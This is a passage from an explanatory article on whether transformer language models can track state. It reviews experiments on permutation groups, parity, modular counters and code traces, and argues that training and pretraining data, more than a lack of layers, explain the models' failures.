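Writing out steps also adds sequential computation, but here it didn't extend the range. When the researchers trained the original Qwen2.5-0.5B to write the full state after every move, it was perfect at 32 moves, right 36 percent of the time at 64 and no better than guessing at 256. Each written step requires only one update, so a lack of layers is an unlikely cause. The model may have had trouble finding its place in a list longer than any it had seen in training. Larger reasoning models can follow a thousand swaps by writing out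 the steps, so the method doesn't always fail at these lengths.

### Failures on problems that a few layers can solve

Two of He and colleagues' other tasks test whether models succeed where a fixed number of layers is enough. Both have 60 possible states, like A5. One is a counter modulo 60, which the four-layer models tracked over 128 updates, as the depth explanation predicts. The other, A4 × Z5, combines the even rearrangements of four objects with a counter modulo 5. On this task, the models found the right class of four states more than 99.9 percent of the time, but they guessed within the class, so they got the exact state only 25 percent of the time. Zhang and Li's models did the same on A4.

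In theory, some fixed number of layers can solve A4 × Z5 at any length. The four-layer method for S3 seems to carry over, though the theory doesn't guarantee that four layers are enough. The class consists of two counters, one modulo 3 and one modulo 5. Once the model has computed the class at each step, it can compute the rest of the state by tracking parities. He and colleagues conclude that a solution exists but that models don't learn it in training.

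Changing the training targets shows this more clearly. Models trained to predict only the final state learned nothing on any of the tasks with 60 or more states, not even the counter modulo 60 over eight updates. The same design solved that counter problem when trained to predict the state after every update.

Parity gave the same result. One layer is enough to compute it, but models trained to report only the parity of an S5 sequence with 16 to 64 updates stayed at chance. When models were trained to report the full state after every update, most runs at these lengths learned the parity.

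In another experiment, He and colleagues let four-layer models write down some of the states. Models that wrote every state scored perfectly, but those that wrote only every second state scored at chance. He and colleagues take this as evidence that the number of written steps must grow with the input. But it also grows with the input when a model writes every second state. And since a four-layer model can track about 30 updates without writing anything, limited depth can hardly explain why these models failed to combine two at a time, so training is the more likely cause.

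### How much data transformers need

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured how many training examples a six-layer transformer and two recurrent networks need to learn a task. One of the recurrent networks was the LSTM, an older design that carries a state along the text. Most of the tests used addition modulo some number, which a transformer can in principle do at any length by counting. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs succeeded.

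The table lists the smallest training sets for networks trained to predict the correct state after every update, on sequences of varying length up to the stated maximum.

| Longest sequence | Transformer, 2 states | LSTM, 2 states | Transformer, 5 states | LSTM, 5 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 | 4 | 671 | 153 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2 | 2 million | 80 |
| 30 | 11,700 | 2 | not learned | 47 |

The transformer needed far more data as sequences got longer, while the LSTM needed less, because each longer sequence gave it more examples of the same update. More states also increased the amount of data needed. With 100 states and at most five updates, the transformer needed 8 million sequences and the LSTM 13,300.

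A lack of layers doesn't explain the transformer's failure at length 30. The same design learned addition modulo 5 from 20,800 training sequences when every sequence had exactly 30 updates. The opening updates of each sequence form a problem of each shorter length, so weights that work for every length up to 30 evidently exist. Training on mixed lengths didn't produce such weights, although the researchers allowed up to 16 million sequences.

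Extra layers did not help much either. When trained only on the final answer, two-layer and six-layer transformers both learned parity on sequences of up to 10 updates, but neither learned it on sequences of up to 20.

Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that transformers learn a separate solution for each length. To test this, they trained one model per length, added up the examples these models needed, and divided the total by the number that a single model needed for all lengths. A ratio above 1 means that training on one length helps with others. For addition modulo 5 on sequences of up to 10 updates, the transformers' ratio was about 1 or less in every format. It was 0.28 when they wrote out the states after reading the input, so a single model needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the separate models combined. The recurrent networks' ratio was far above 1 in every format except this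 one. The pattern was the same for S5.

This evidence about what the models learn is indirect, since it comes from how much data they need and not from their hidden states. It may not contradict Li and colleagues' finding that some transformers merge blocks by a rule that works at many lengths, because their models trained only on sequences of 100 updates. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments, the mixture of lengths made learning hard.

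### When code rarely shows the state

Ordinary text mentions the state only now and then, unlike experiments that supply it after every update. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses data closer to ordinary text: records of Python sessions in which commands rearrange the values of five variables and occasional print commands show some of them. The model learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. No print shows all the values, because a full report would let the model ignore everything before it.

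Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small pretrained transformer, was fine-tuned on sessions of 64 commands. Its accuracy fell quickly as the gap between prints grew from one command to four, even when each command was a simple swap. When commands could rearrange all five variables at once, the model failed to learn the task.

They also trained three models of about 280 million parameters from random weights on 15,000 such sessions, with gaps of up to eight commands. The transformer did not learn to track the variables. A recurrent DeltaNet that could reverse the sign of stored information learned to track them perfectly and kept working on longer sessions, but a version without that ability did not. These results fit the depth explanation, because a recurrent network gets another sequential step with every token. They would fit equally well if the transformer had too little training data. Li and colleagues'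 small transformers learned to compose permutations, but they trained on far more sequences and were given the correct state after every update.

### Three possible causes

"Transformers can't track state" can mean three different things:

- The network can't express the solution, so no choice of weights would work.
- Suitable weights exist, but training doesn't find them.
- Ordinary text gives a model little reason to learn the skill during pretraining.

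Each needs a different remedy. More layers or more passes would help with the first. The second may require better training targets, more data or a different design, and the third may require different pretraining text.

The A5 results fit the first explanation best but don't prove it, because no theorem rules out tracking nine updates with two layers, and better training might let the models track more updates. The results on A4 × Z5, parity and addition modulo 5 fit the second explanation, because a few layers are enough for those tasks and the models had the relevant examples.

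A lack of layers cannot explain why pretrained models fail at two updates. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-0.5B could follow about 26 moves in a single pass through its original 24 layers. Li and colleagues' 12-layer Pythia models could follow about a hundred. Networks of this kind can therefore handle two updates, and they can learn to do so from their pretrained weights when training supplies the correct states.

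This leaves the second and third explanations, which probably reinforce each other. When a text names the objects being moved, a model can often continue it correctly without combining updates. When combining them would help, the text seldom gives the state after each update, and the experiments above show that transformers learn poorly without those intermediate states.

Real code can also leave its state uncertain. Siems and colleagues give the example of a program that swaps two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. A reader can't tell whether the swap happened until the program prints something. Until then, the best prediction is an even chance for each order, so such passages teach a model little about tracking one definite state.

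He and colleagues also tested four pretrained Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt named 60 orientations of an object, listed some rotations and included a table showing where each rotation leads. When the researchers replaced the written reasoning with filler text, the models were at or near chance after only four rotations on A5, A4 × Z5 and the counter modulo 60. The researchers had expected the last two to suffer little, because a fixed number of layers can solve them.

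That comparison was not a fair test of counting, because a model would first have to identify the table of orientation names as a description of a counter. A simpler task in the same study avoids this problem by asking which side of a coin faces up after four steps, each of which flips it or leaves it alone. With filler in place of their reasoning, the models answered correctly between 46 and 56 percent of the time. One layer is enough to compute the answer, so limited depth can't explain these errors.

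The filler may have caused some of these failures. It also hurt the models when they only had to count marked items in a text, lowering Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 97 to 17 percent on the longest version. A cleaner test would give the same network two kinds of pretraining, one with many passages that require combining updates and one without, and then ask both versions for direct answers. StateBench made a similar comparison between pretrained models and models trained on the task, but those models also differed in size.
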